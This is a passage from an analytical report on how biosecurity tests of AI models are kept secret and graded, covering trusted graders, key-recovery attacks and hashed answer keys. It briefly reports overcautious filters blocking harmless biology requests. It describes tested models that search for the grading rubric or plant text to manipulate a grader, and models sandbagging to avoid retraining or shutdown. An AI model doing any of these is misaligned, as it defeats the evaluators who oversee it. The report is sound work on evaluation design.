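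Anthropic has loosened these restrictions more than once. In August it changed an earlier version, Fable 5, to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It kept the blocks on sensitive subjects such as virology. Fable 5.2 then blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. A threshold based on caution can therefore seriously hinder researchers before anyone knows how much danger it prevents.

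### Early warning or poor predictor

People who treat knowledge scores as an early warning argue that, of the things an attacker needs, knowledge is the easiest for a language model to supply. Scores are available before release, when a company can still act on them. This matters most for open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. If developers waited for a trial to show that novices were succeeding, the models that helped them would already be in use.

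They can also argue that the trials test the wrong people. People with university training in biology can ask better questions and spot bad answers, so Chan and colleagues expect that they may gain more than complete novices. Organised groups can combine a model's advice with their own skills and equipment, and insiders may already have access to a laboratory. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This shows that novices are not the only concern, although it doesn't show that Claude gave the scientists dangerous help.

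The opposing view is that materials and manual skill matter so much more than knowledge that a score is weak evidence about harm. Its supporters can point out that models were outscoring typical virologists by 2024, yet neither the laboratory trial nor the controlled planning studies found a clear benefit to novices in biology. If every new model sets off a warning and the predicted effect doesn't appear, the warning stops being useful for deciding which models need restrictions.

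That record is weaker than it looks. The RAND study could detect only very large effects, Reflection had no comparison group working without a model, and Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. The study by Gupta and colleagues is better evidence, but it measured plans, not results. If each study would probably miss a moderate effect, their agreement doesn't show that there isn't one.

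The claim about bottlenecks is also partly untested. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a laboratory and a stock of materials, so their trial didn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get them. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, researchers overstate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is, and current models can accurately guide a user through a hazardous laboratory procedure. But a novice may not be able to follow accurate guidance successfully, and that is the step where the 2025 models fell short.

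On present evidence, a high score is a good reason to test a model further and prepare safeguards, but a poor basis for estimating how likely an attack is. The main disagreement is whether better models will remove the remaining obstacles. Researchers could test this by repeating the laboratory trial with models from late 2026 and enough participants to detect a doubling of the odds of completion. If many more novices finished, the rise in scores would look like a timely warning. A completion rate still near 6% despite better advice would greatly strengthen the case that manual skill is the main barrier.

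## Leaving the answer key with a trusted grader

Most of the harder tests that companies use in these decisions are private, so a trusted grader usually holds the answer key, marks the model's answers and reports only the result. SecureBio does this with its own tests, and some government institutes test models in a similar way. The arrangement needs no special technology, but the public has to trust the grader, and the grader usually has to trust the developer with the questions.

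### What each party learns

The table follows a test in which the grader sends questions to a model over the internet.

| Step | Developer learns | Grader learns | Public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write the questions and key | What the test covers | Questions and key | What the test covers, if the grader describes it |
| The two sides agree which version to test | The terms | Which version the developer says it is providing | Usually nothing |
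| The grader sends the questions | The questions, if it keeps logs | Nothing new | Nothing |
| The model answers | The answers, if it keeps logs | The answers | Nothing |
| The grader marks the answers | Nothing | Which answers are right | Nothing |
| The grader reports the total | The total | Nothing new | The total, if somebody publishes it |

The third step is the hardest to protect. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare AI tests with the SAT, the American college admissions exam. Students have limited memories and are unlikely to spread many of the questions. A model has to receive the full text of every question each time it is tested, which puts a copy on the developer's servers that the company could store or later use for training.

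A developer that logs the answers too has an unmarked attempt at the key, but the total alone doesn't show which answers are right.

The two sides can also reverse the exchange. The developer runs the model on the questions and sends the answers to the grader. The developer then definitely has the questions, and the grader can't tell whether the answers came from the model or were edited first.

### Variants of the arrangement

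A grader can lend the whole test to the developer under contract. Reflection AI ran SecureBio's tests on its own model, Beam, and the release of World-Class Biology it used included reference explanations and marking rubrics. Other large AI companies have used *ABC-Bench* on their models, and SecureBio offers *BioTIER* to developers for testing before release. This is cheap and fast, and the developer can test early versions that it would not show to an outsider. But the developer then grades itself, and there is another copy of the answer key to protect.

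The contract can limit what the borrower does. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, keeps its high-risk prompts and responses out of public repositories and sets terms for access. Applicants state their research purpose, intended use, affiliation and plan for handling the data. They agree not to pass the material on, use it to make models more capable or reproduce sensitive parts in public, and they may receive only the part they need. The lender then has a record of who holds the material and grounds for complaint if it leaks. But the lender can't recall a leaked key and will rarely be able to see whether a company has trained on it.

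In a second variant, the grader keeps the key and queries the model after the developer promises not to log the prompts. The grader usually can't verify that the promise is kept. According to Truong and colleagues, Scale AI therefore excludes from its private SEAL rankings any model that may already have been exposed to the prompts. In effect, a question can't be reused once a developer's servers have received it.

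Open models avoid this difficulty because the grader can download the weights and run the test on its own machines. The developer then learns only the score.

A government can also run the test. The American standards institute, NIST, has long done this for face recognition. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on images that the companies don't see, often keeping those images secret after the test. A language model company might be reluctant to hand over its weights, so a government tester may have to query the model from outside. A government tester has the advantages that it doesn't sell models and can more easily handle classified material. Several developers already share many details of their tests with national institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The public may learn very little from this, because an institute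 can advise a developer without publishing anything.

Finally, authors can publish a small sample and restrict the rest. *BioSecBench-Refusal* publishes two of its 107 tasks, one routine and one with a hidden hazard. Readers can see what the tasks look like, but can learn little about the quality of the other 105. If one task in ten were faulty, two tasks chosen at random would both be sound 81% of the time, and authors don't usually choose their examples at random.

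### Marking written answers

The answer key to a multiple-choice test is easy to keep secret, because a program can do the marking by comparing letters, and a list of letters is meaningless without the questions. Written answers need a rubric that says what a good answer contains. For a hazardous question, the rubric is itself hazardous, and everyone who marks with it has to read it.

When people grade the answers, readers need to know who the graders were and how well they agreed. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Developers would report the number of graders and their qualifications, whether the graders knew if an answer came from a person or a model, and how they settled disagreements. Frequent disagreement may mean that the rubric is ambiguous, and outsiders who can't read the rubric have no other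 way to find that out.

Using more graders makes the marks more reliable but exposes the key to more people.

Models mark faster and more cheaply, but McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise answers from their own family and mark them more generously. The developers' standard therefore also covers whether anyone checked the model's marks against those of human experts. The three models that marked World-Class Biology for Reflection, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, were also among the 13 models in the comparison, so each helped to mark its own answers. The majority vote limits the effect of this bias, because one biased model changes the result only when the other two disagree.

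A grading model needs the question, the answer and the rubric in its prompt, which creates several ways for the key to escape:

- If the grading model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the key and could log it.
- If the grading model explains its marks, the explanations repeat parts of the rubric. An evaluator who sends them to the developer as feedback is sending pieces of the key.
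- The answer comes from the model under test, which could include text that tries to make the grader award a mark or repeat its instructions.

An evaluator can block the first route by running an open model as the grader on its own machines, although the best available grader may be a closed model. To block the others, the evaluator has to keep the grader's explanations as secret as the rubric and prevent the tested model from reading the grader's output. If the tested model can open files, the rubric also has to be on a different machine, because some models, including Beam, search for it.

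*ABC-Bench* favours programs that check the finished work over rubrics, so that anyone can reproduce the scores. Such a program can also reduce the need for a written key. For instance, a program could mark a loaf by checking its weight and the temperature at its centre, without containing the recipe. This works when a good answer has properties that a program can measure, but it would be hard to do for an explanation of why an experiment failed.

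### A rubric with steps left out

Another way to make a rubric safer is to remove its most dangerous parts. The consultancy Nemesys Insights, with help from two outside specialists, did this when it built the rubric for Reflection's trial with 20 novices.

Suppose that baking a rye loaf takes five equally important steps, but the rubric lists only three. One baker gets only the three listed steps right. Another gets one listed step and both unlisted steps right. Each has 60% of the recipe, but the first scores 100% and the second 33%. With an incomplete rubric, a plan can score high when it is far from complete, or score low even though it includes the difficult parts.

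The omitted steps are probably atypical. If Lewis and colleagues are right that the hardest pieces to find are the most hazardous, a cautious designer would remove those pieces. A strong model is also most likely to outperform a weak one on them. Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 is fair in that both groups faced the same rubric, but it would miss an advantage that lay mainly in the omitted steps.

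The scoring formula adds to the problem. Rubric items made up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on how far a plan got through the stages in order. An error in a step missing from the rubric would not interrupt the plan's measured progress, although it might stop the real experiment.

A grader that never shares its rubric has less reason to leave dangerous steps out of it. In Reflection's trial, the client could adjust the weights of the rubric's items, so the rubric presumably had to be safe for Reflection's staff to read. If the consultancy had kept a complete rubric to itself, marked the plans and returned only scores, fewer people would have seen the dangerous steps and the scores would have been more valid. But Reflection would have had to trust scores it couldn't check.

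### What the totals give away

Even a grader that returns only a total may reveal the key if it accepts repeated submissions. Bricman describes an attack in which someone changes one answer at a time and sees how the total changes. This takes at most 21 submissions on the ten-question bread quiz and at most 201 on a test with 100 four-option questions.

The average number of runs is lower. An attacker who starts from random answers needs about 151, because the first change to each answer settles half of the questions. An attacker who starts from the answers of a model that gets 80% right needs about 114, because the first change usually lowers the total, which confirms the original answer.

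An attacker can also change several answers at once. If changing ten answers lowers the total by ten, all ten old answers were right, and the attacker has confirmed them in a single run. But no method can guarantee finding the whole key in fewer than 31 runs. The test has 4¹⁰⁰ possible keys, and each run returns one of only 101 totals, so 30 runs can produce at most 101³⁰ different sequences of totals, which is slightly fewer than the number of keys.

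The number of runs an attacker needs to recover the answer key depends heavily on what the grader returns. The table shows how many runs it would take at most for 100 questions, if the attacker changes one answer for each total the grader reports.

| Questions and report | Most runs needed |
|---|---|
| Four options, one total | 201 |
| Four options, total rounded to the nearest five | A little over 300 |
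| Four options, separate totals for ten topics of ten questions | 21 |
| Five true-or-false statements, all of which must be right, one total | 3,001 |

Rounding helps less than one might expect. Suppose the grader rounds to the nearest five and the true total is 70. The attacker changes answers until the reported total drops to 65, which happens at a true total of 67. One more right answer would now raise the report to 70. The attacker can then try the other three options on each question in turn, and if none of them raises the report, the existing answer was right.

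Rounding does cost readers little, though, because the margin of error on 100 questions is usually larger than the rounding.

Reporting a separate total for each topic is much worse for secrecy, because the attacker can work on all ten topics in the same run. Detailed reports are still desirable, since readers would learn a lot about a model's knowledge from a breakdown by topic.

The multiple-response format of the VCT protects the key much better. A five-statement question has 32 possible answers and gives no credit for partly correct ones, so the attacker can't tell when a guess is close. But the figure of 3,001 is a worst case for someone who starts out knowing little. An attacker whose model already answers most questions correctly would need far fewer runs.

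Limiting the number of runs is more effective than rounding. If an attacker has five runs and changes one answer at a time, the first run gives a starting total and the rest reveal two to four of the 100 answers. The limit has to apply to the question set, not to each model. Otherwise, a developer that released ten models a year and got five runs for each would have 50 runs on the same questions.

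A grader can protect the answers further by using new questions for every run, so that nobody can work out a particular answer from a change in the total score. Truong and colleagues recommend changing hidden questions regularly, generating new ones and limiting a model's exposure to them. Li and colleagues spent roughly $55 a question, so 100 new questions would cost about $5,500 at that rate. Questions that require a virologist's own laboratory experience presumably cost more. The grader also has to show that each new set is as hard as the last, or nobody can compare the scores.

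I doubt large developers pose much of a threat here. The attack requires control over individual answers, and a grader with a few known clients would notice 200 nearly identical submissions. The danger is greater for a service that marks answers from anyone. If the grader queries the model directly, the attack is harder but still possible, because a developer that recognises a question can replace the model's answer before the grader receives it.

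### Whether outsiders can believe the score

A reader who sees that a model scored 58% on a private test can't tell whether the questions were good, the marking was correct or the grader reported the result honestly. Bricman warns that mandatory testing behind closed doors might erode trust and stifle development. McCaslin and colleagues mention a worrying example from another industry, in which Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars.

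The grader may also have a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues note that Scale AI both ranks developers' models and sells the developers training data, which could resemble the tests. A client paying for a test of dangerous knowledge will usually want a low score, which could tempt the grader to give one. A biosecurity organisation could be tempted to report high scores, because alarming results attract attention. Readers cannot rule out dishonesty, although these incentives are not evidence of it.

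Selective reporting can mislead even when every score is accurate. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best result. A developer worried about restrictions could instead publish only its lowest score on a test of hazardous knowledge.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions, answer key and scoring rules private while publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT works roughly this way. Its owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

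They acknowledge two more extreme positions. Supporters of complete openness say any hidden part of a test can conceal bias and favours people with privileged access. These supporters would keep adding new questions to deal with contamination. Supporters of complete secrecy answer that models can memorise whatever becomes public, so an uncontaminated score matters more than letting others repeat the test.

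This debate is mainly about contamination, which can be addressed by replacing the contaminated questions. The argument for openness is weaker when the answers are dangerous, because new questions can't make a published answer key harmless. But the hazard does not justify hiding everything. Truong and colleagues count the scoring rules as private content, yet knowing that the VCT gives no credit for a partly right answer doesn't teach anyone virology. Readers who didn't know this rule would find the experts' score of 22% very hard to interpret.

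A public design is also harder to achieve for these tests than for the SAT. Authors can describe how they wrote the questions and recruited the experts. But the SAT also has studies on university grades. The equivalent for these tests would be evidence that models with higher scores give people more help in a laboratory, and the trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to settle whether they do.

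*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide by the AAIMES Network of government institutions that test AI, recommends openness by default. It asks evaluators to publish at least a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. For datasets about weapons, it would let evaluators share the contents only with vetted recipients who need them for a legitimate purpose. Everyone else should get an account of how the dataset's creators built and checked it, perhaps with some artificial examples. In this scheme, the public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can get sensitive details under controls, and developers may need to know the specific weaknesses to fix them.

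McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that party vouching for them. They also want an example question and answer for each test, with the dangerous parts blacked out, and a note on whether the example is typical. They ask developers to say which scores would count as evidence that a model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether they chose those thresholds before the test. Publishing the thresholds reveals nothing hazardous, and it would answer thezvi's complaint that readers can't tell what result would have changed Anthropic's decision.

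An independent party can check the grading as well as read the questions. If a grader has marked 10 out of 100 answers wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, a second expert who re-marks 20 answers chosen at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the errors. The second expert does only a fifth of the original work and sees only a fifth of the key.

Repeating the whole test is a stronger check. OpenAI and SecureBio separately ran the VCT on GPT-6 Astra and got scores two points apart, although they treated refusals differently. This agreement makes a serious marking error by either organisation less likely, but it doesn't rule out mistakes in the answer key, which would affect both scores.

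None of these checks shows that the developer gave the grader the same model it later released. Outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how companies build their models, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verifying AI systems. Secure enclaves might let a grader confirm which model it is testing without either side revealing its secrets.

An attestation also requires readers to trust whoever makes it. Readers who doubt SecureBio may believe a government institute, but readers in another country may believe neither. Adding an auditor from each country would help, but it would also give more people access to the key. Bricman instead proposes publishing a scrambled form of the key that anyone can use to check an answer they already have.

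## Publishing hashed answers instead of the answers

Websites face a similar problem with passwords, because a site has to recognise the right password without letting a thief who copies its files read it. Careful sites therefore store only a hash of each password, a fixed-length code that a hash function can compute from any text. Computing the hash is easy, but the only practical way to recover the text is to guess it, hash the guess and see whether the hashes match. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

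In 2023, Bricman proposed hashmarking, a scheme that protects the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge the way websites protect passwords. Test developers publish the questions in plain text and the answers as hashes. Anyone can then mark a model's answers without a trusted grader.

### How the experts build the key

The scheme needs several experts and an auditor, who organises the test but never receives an answer in plain text. It has four steps:

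1. Each expert writes questions and answers about their own subject, hashes each answer together with its question, and sends the auditor the questions and the hashes.
2. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the other experts wrote, without the hashes. The experts answer the questions they are confident about and leave the rest blank. They hash their answers in the same way and send back the hashes.
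3. The auditor drops every question that too few experts answered, and every question on which the experts' hashes don't agree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

Suppose three bakers each write ten questions, and each then answers the twenty that the other two wrote. The same answer to the same question always gives the same hash. If all three hashes for a question match, the auditor knows that the bakers agree without learning their answer.

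Hashing the answers improves on using a trusted grader because nobody has to hold the whole key in plain text. Each expert knows only the answers to their own questions and to those they could answer anyway. A thief who broke into the auditor's computer would find the rejected questions, but little else that the auditor wasn't about to publish.

### Marking an answer

To mark a model's answer, an evaluator hashes it together with the question and checks whether

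H(question, model's answer) = published hash

where H is the hash function. Suppose the question is "Which kitchen powder is pure sodium bicarbonate?" and the experts hashed the answer "baking soda". The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Model's answer | Hash | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| baking soda | 4e91c7… | Right |
| Baking soda | b07c22… | Wrong |
| baking-soda | e5d80a… | Wrong |
| bicarbonate of soda | 19fa36… | Wrong |
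| baking powder | 73b1e4… | Wrong |

Only the last of the four rejected answers is a mistake about baking. The other three are correct but fail because of a capital letter, a hyphen and the usual British name for the same powder. Changing one character changes the whole hash, so the evaluator can't tell that an answer was close. The test can therefore underestimate a model's knowledge by marking correct answers wrong when they are worded differently.

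Authors can prevent some of these failures by telling everyone to use lower case and leave out punctuation before hashing. Synonyms are harder to handle. Authors could publish a separate hash for each accepted name, but they would have to think of all the names in advance, and each extra hash gives a guesser another way to succeed.

Bricman recommends asking for answers that have a standard form, such as the standard name of a chemical or its structure in SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as lines of text. But ethanol can be either "CCO" or "OCC" in SMILES, so the question writer would also have to specify which program should produce the text.

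### What agreement between the hashes shows

When the experts' hashes agree, the auditor has some evidence that the answer is right. But if the hashes differ, the auditor can't tell whether the experts gave different answers or wrote the same answer differently. If three experts each had an 80% chance of choosing the usual wording, all three would choose it only about half the time, so the auditor would throw away about half of the questions to which they all knew the answer.

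The reviewers of the Virology Capabilities Test could read each question with its answer and fix any problems they noticed. A hashmark's auditor can't, because the auditor isn't allowed to see the answers. Agreement among the experts also doesn't protect against a mistake they all share, and once the auditor has published the hashes, outsiders can't read the answer key to look for errors.

The agreement rule also removes many of the hardest questions. Virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. If two other experts had to match the author's answer on questions that hard, and their successes were independent, only about one question in twenty would pass (0.221²). In practice more would pass, because experts tend to succeed on the same easy questions. Those questions would mostly test what many specialists already know, and a model is more likely to answer them correctly.

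### Slow hashing

Many hash functions are fast, which makes it easier to find an answer by guessing. Tippe and Berner (2025) write in *Evaluating Argon2 Adoption and Effectiveness in Real-World Software* that attackers with suitable hardware can test billions of passwords a second against an older function such as SHA-256. At that speed, testing 10,000 possible answers would take a few millionths of a second.

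Slow hash functions increase the computation needed for each guess. *Argon2*, by Biryukov, Dinu and Khovratovich, introduced one for protecting "low-entropy secrets", which an attacker could guess fairly easily. Argon2 fills a chosen amount of the computer's memory with data and can go over it several times. An attacker who wants to make a thousand guesses at once therefore needs a thousand times as much memory, which makes specialised chips less useful.

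Bricman suggests a version of this function called argon2id, with 100 MiB of memory and 128 passes. He reports that each hash takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. The setting for websites that Tippe and Berner describe uses 46 MiB and a single pass, so each of his hashes takes roughly 280 times as much work. A minute is too long for a website login, but an evaluator could leave a computer to mark 100 answers in 100 minutes.

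The estimate of one hash a minute is probably too slow. An earlier version of the paper gave the same speed for 32 passes, not 128. *Hash Algorithms* (2023), a programmer's page, reports that one pass over 64 MB took 0.07 seconds on a laptop with a closely related version of Argon2. At that rate, 128 passes over 100 MiB would take about 14 seconds. The comparison isn't exact because the laptop used two parallel threads, but an attacker might well be several times faster than the figures below suggest.

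### Why the question goes into the hash

A salt is text that a system hashes together with a secret. A hashmark uses the question as the salt, so hashes of guesses for one question can't be reused for another.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and every answer is a name from the same list of 10,000. Without a salt, an attacker could hash the list once, which would take a week on one core, and look up all 100 answers. With the question as salt, the attacker would have to hash the list again for each question, which would take nearly two years.

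The salt also hides repeated answers. Without salt, if "rye" were the answer to two questions, both answers would have the same hash, and a reader could see that they matched.

Using the question as a salt doesn't make a single answer harder to guess, because an attacker can read the question and include it in every guess. It also means honest evaluators have to copy each question exactly, since an extra space would make a correct answer fail to match the published hash.

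### What guessing costs

An attacker can download a hashmark and test guesses without anyone noticing. The table shows how long it would take to try every possible answer to one question at one hash a minute. The price is based on an assumed rent of five cents an hour for a processor core.

| Kind of answer | Possible answers | One core | 1,000 cores | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 4 minutes | 1 minute | Under 1 cent |
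| Ten true-or-false statements | 1,024 | 17 hours | 2 minutes | 85 cents |
| One name from a list | 10,000 | 1 week | 10 minutes | $8.33 |
| Two different names from the list, in any order | About 50 million | 95 years | 35 days | About $42,000 |

On average, an attacker finds the answer about halfway through the possible answers. Using 1,000 cores costs the same as using one, because the attacker rents them for a thousandth of the time. Memory isn't a serious obstacle either, since making 1,000 guesses at once takes only about 100 gigabytes.

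Multiple-choice tests are therefore unsuitable for hashmarking. If WMDP-Bio had published hashes instead of letters, an attacker could have recovered all 1,273 answers in three and a half days on a single core.

The multiple-response format also loses most of its advantage. A trusted grader can limit the number of guesses, but anyone can check unlimited guesses against a public hash, and each takes only a minute of computing. A question from the Virology Capabilities Test has between four and ten statements, so trying every possible answer would take between 16 minutes and 17 hours on one core.

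Making the hash slower doesn't change the ratio of the attacker's work to the honest evaluator's. Suppose each hash takes *c* minutes and the right answer is number *r* on the attacker's list of guesses. The evaluator needs *c* minutes to mark one answer, and the attacker needs *r* × *c* minutes to find the right one. Making the hash ten times slower multiplies both times by ten, so the attacker still does *r* times as much work. Choosing answers that are harder to guess is the only way to increase that ratio.

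Research on passwords supports this. Tippe and Berner simulated attacks on 16.4 million passwords that leaked from the website RockYou in 2009, leaving out any shorter than eight characters. With a budget of one dollar per account, an attacker recovered 99.8% of the passwords if they were hashed with SHA-256, and still recovered 96.9% if they were hashed with Argon2 using 2,048 MiB of memory.

Slow hashing helped much more when the researchers doubled the passwords' estimated strength in bits. With these stronger passwords, Argon2 using only 46 MiB of memory reduced the attacker's success rate by 42.5% compared with SHA-256 on the same budget.

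The researchers estimate that at least three-quarters of the RockYou passwords would take about 50,000 guesses or more, so a name from a list of 10,000 is a weak secret by comparison. Science uses a limited number of names, so few scientific answers that an expert can write in one unambiguous way are as hard to guess as a good password.

### Any public key confirms guesses

Any method that lets the public check whether an answer is right has this problem, not just hashing, because an attacker can use the same check to test guesses. An answer stays secret only as long as an attacker can't make enough guesses to reach it.

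The attacker can use a language model to choose which answers on the list to try first. Suppose a secret bread recipe uses one of 10,000 flour blends, and a model names the right blend in 2% of its attempts. If the attacker asks it 100 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), even though the model would score only 2% on an ordinary exam and seem not to know the answer. Hashing 100 answers takes 100 minutes on one core and costs about eight cents.

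On a test with 1,000 questions like this one, the attacker would recover about 870 answers for at most $83. Real models would usually recover fewer, because they repeat mistakes and may never produce some answers. Even so, a low score on a single attempt doesn't show that the answers are safe from the model.

The hash gives the attacker a way to check answers, which the model can't provide. After 100 attempts, the attacker has up to 100 candidate blends and doesn't know which is right. A computer can use the hash to pick out the right one in under two hours, whereas without the hash a baker would have to bake up to 100 loaves.

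Bricman acknowledges this attack and says slow hashing and salting are the scheme's only defences against it. He replies that a hashmark only has to make the answers hard enough to recover that an attacker would prefer another source. He also argues that a model which finds the right answer after repeated attempts already has the knowledge to a limited extent.

He qualifies the second point, because a program that tries every possible string of letters will also find the answer eventually, and it would be misleading to say the program knew it. He suggests treating knowledge as a matter of degree, measured by how efficiently someone narrows down the possibilities. An expert needs very few guesses, a person with a good list needs more, and a program trying random letters needs an enormous number.

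This is a sensible account of what the model knows, but the risk depends on what its user learns. A user who finds the answer by checking a ranked list against the hash learns something that neither the user nor the model knew before. The scheme then fails in its second aim, which is to stop people from learning more than they already knew. The point about cost is much weaker when the user would otherwise need a long series of experiments than when the answer is already in a library.

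Authors could test for this weakness before they publish, for example by asking the best available models for 1,000 guesses at each question and dropping every question where a guess matches the hash. This would cost about 83 cents a question. But every current model would then score close to zero on the remaining questions. The test would become informative only when a better model began to answer correctly, and anyone with access to that model could use it to recover the answer key.

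Open models make this worse, because anyone can run them as often as they like and no developer can spot the repeated questions. Nobody can withdraw the hashes once they are public. Unlike a leaked password, the answer to a scientific question can't be changed, so it becomes easier to guess as models improve and computing gets cheaper.

### No credit for being close

Hashing limits the scheme to questions with short, exact answers. Bricman wants answers that are "obscure, yet unambiguous", but these requirements conflict. A single letter is easy to match but also easy to guess. A long explanation of why an experiment failed is very hard to guess, but two experts would never write it in the same words.

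Hashing several short answers together makes them harder to guess. Suppose test developers join five answers, each from a list of 10,000 names, and publish only one hash for all five. If a model puts each right answer among its first 100 guesses, an attacker using it has 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations to try. That would take 19 years on 1,000 cores.

Hashing five answers together makes the test much coarser. A model that gets each answer right 80% of the time gets all five right only about a third of the time, and when it fails, the evaluator can't tell whether it missed one answer or all five. The protection also disappears quickly as models get better. If each right answer is among a model's first ten guesses, there are only 100,000 combinations to try, which takes 100 minutes on 1,000 cores.

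Bricman sees one advantage in marking answers as entirely right or entirely wrong. It makes a hashmark harder to use for training a model, because the model gets no partial credit for coming closer. Somebody could still try to use a hashmark as an automatic marker in training, and a model that had learned to find such answers could be more dangerous than the answers themselves. The slow hash also makes each training step take longer.

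This offers only modest protection. Developers now routinely train models on mathematics and programming using only right-or-wrong marks, which works as long as the model is sometimes right. Someone training on a hashmark would also need to hash each different answer only once. After finding the right one, they could mark every later attempt by comparing plain text, without any more hashing.

### False scores and dishonest models

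A hashmark doesn't stop a developer from lying about its model's score. Bricman writes that the scheme is useful only to people who genuinely want to know what their own models can do. Outsiders can check an open model's score by repeating the test, but a closed model's refusals and filters may interfere with the test.

Developers would be tempted to report falsely low scores on this kind of test, and these are harder to disprove than falsely high ones. A checker can ask a developer that claims a high score to produce the right answers, although this reveals them to the checker. Producing wrong answers doesn't prove that a low score is real, because anyone can do it.

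Bricman hoped that cryptographic proofs would eventually solve this problem. In *P4Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues have since proposed using them to make test results publicly verifiable.

The scheme doesn't detect sandbagging either. Bricman distinguishes models that have learned to tell people what they like to hear from more advanced ones that might hide their knowledge to avoid being changed or shut down. He thinks researchers could partly correct the first kind by adjusting a model's internal activations while it runs, but he expects this to work less well if models develop deliberate strategies for hiding what they know.

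Publishing the questions may make sandbagging easier, because a model trained on internet text could recognise questions from a well-known hashmark and infer that it was being tested.

### Hiding the dangerous questions among others

Hashing the answers leaves the questions in plain text, so they can still draw attention to dangerous topics (an "attention hazard"), and the visible secrecy may attract more. Bricman worries about people with harmful aims and about people who would try to crack the answer key to show off their skill in computer security or the subject itself.

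His first remedy is to add less sensitive questions as decoys. He takes the idea from password leaks, which may expose millions of hashed passwords at once. Most belong to accounts that nobody cares about, so attackers can't give much attention to any one password. A hashmark could likewise contain many questions, only a few of them sensitive.

Decoys make the score harder to interpret. In Bricman's example, 10% of the questions on a test are high-stakes and the rest are decoys. A model could then score 90% without answering any of the high-stakes questions correctly, or 10% by answering only those correctly. He considers both cases extremely unlikely.

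The problem remains in less extreme cases. Suppose a test has 900 decoys and 100 dangerous questions, and two models each know 95% of the decoys. One knows none of the dangerous answers and scores 85.5%. The other knows half of them and scores 90.5%. A reader who sees only these totals would think the models were nearly equal, and couldn't tell whether the second was better at the dangerous questions or slightly better at the decoys.

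An auditor who kept a private list of the decoys could publish a separate score for the dangerous questions. The developer would have to tell the auditor which questions its model got right, and the public would have to trust the auditor to calculate the score correctly. This brings back a trusted party, but the auditor's secret list would contain no answers.

Decoys also offer only limited protection. With nine decoys for every dangerous question, an attacker who can't tell them apart has to make ten times as many guesses. If the answers come from a list of 10,000 names, recovering all 100 dangerous answers would cost about $8,300 instead of $830. Someone who knows the subject, or has a model that can tell the questions apart, could probably pick out the dangerous questions first and avoid most of the extra cost. A few questions may reveal so much that they would be unsafe to publish with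 any number of decoys.

### Unlocking the test in stages

Another of Bricman's remedies is to encrypt the more sensitive questions, so that only someone who already knows the answers to the first batch can read the second. The reader gets the key to the second batch by hashing a right answer from the first again with a different salt, such as "stage2". The key could instead be a hash of all the first batch's answers joined together. At the extreme, each batch could contain a single question.

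Requiring all the answers in the first batch adds little security over requiring one, because a hashmark also includes a separate hash for each of those answers, which evaluators need for marking. If the batch has ten questions and each answer comes from a list of 10,000 names, there are 10⁴⁰ possible combinations, but an attacker can find the answers one at a time, with at most 100,000 guesses, and then join them together. On 1,000 cores this takes less than two hours.

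The separate hashes could be left out, but then an evaluator could not score the first batch, only find out whether the model got everything right.

Stages can also lead evaluators to underestimate what a model knows. A model that knows each answer with 90% probability has only a 35% chance of getting all ten in the first batch right, so it would usually not reach the second. With one question per stage, it would answer about nine questions on average before its first mistake, even on a test of 100. An evaluator could easily mistake that for a score of 9%. Allowing several attempts at each question would reduce this problem, but attackers also get through the stages by making repeated attempts.

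Bricman points out that stages partly conflict with decoys, because decoys are meant to spread people's attention over many questions, while stages concentrate it on the few that everyone can read. A test whose levels unlock one after another may also appeal to the people he worries about, who like to show that they can break things.

He also considers rewriting the questions in a form that people can't read but models still respond to normally. He doubts this would work for long, because an attacker could use a model to translate them back.

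### Use since 2023

There appears to be no publicly released hashmark, and no published score for any model on one. In *Towards AI Safety Infrastructure*, the outline of a talk Bricman gave after writing the paper, his company Straumli AI says it already uses the protocol, but doesn't name a test or give any results.

The lack of uptake may be due to the format of the private tests that developers rely on most. These tests either offer only a few possible answers, which an attacker could try quickly, or ask for written explanations, which evaluators can't mark by comparing hashes. To use hashing, developers would have to commission new questions with short, obscure answers, which would be a poor measure of the troubleshooting skills that most concern them.

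*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* recommends encrypting test data before publishing it, mainly to keep it out of training data. Unlike a hash, encrypted text can be turned back into the original by anyone with the key. The proposal assumes that everyone involved wants clean tests and will cooperate, so it isn't designed to stop someone looking for the answers.

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Building trust in proprietary model benchmarks using cryptographically secure environments* a test of a proprietary model in which neither side could see the other's secrets. The test relied on secure hardware and did not require anyone to publish an answer key, hashed or not.

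## Altered answer keys and zero-knowledge proofs

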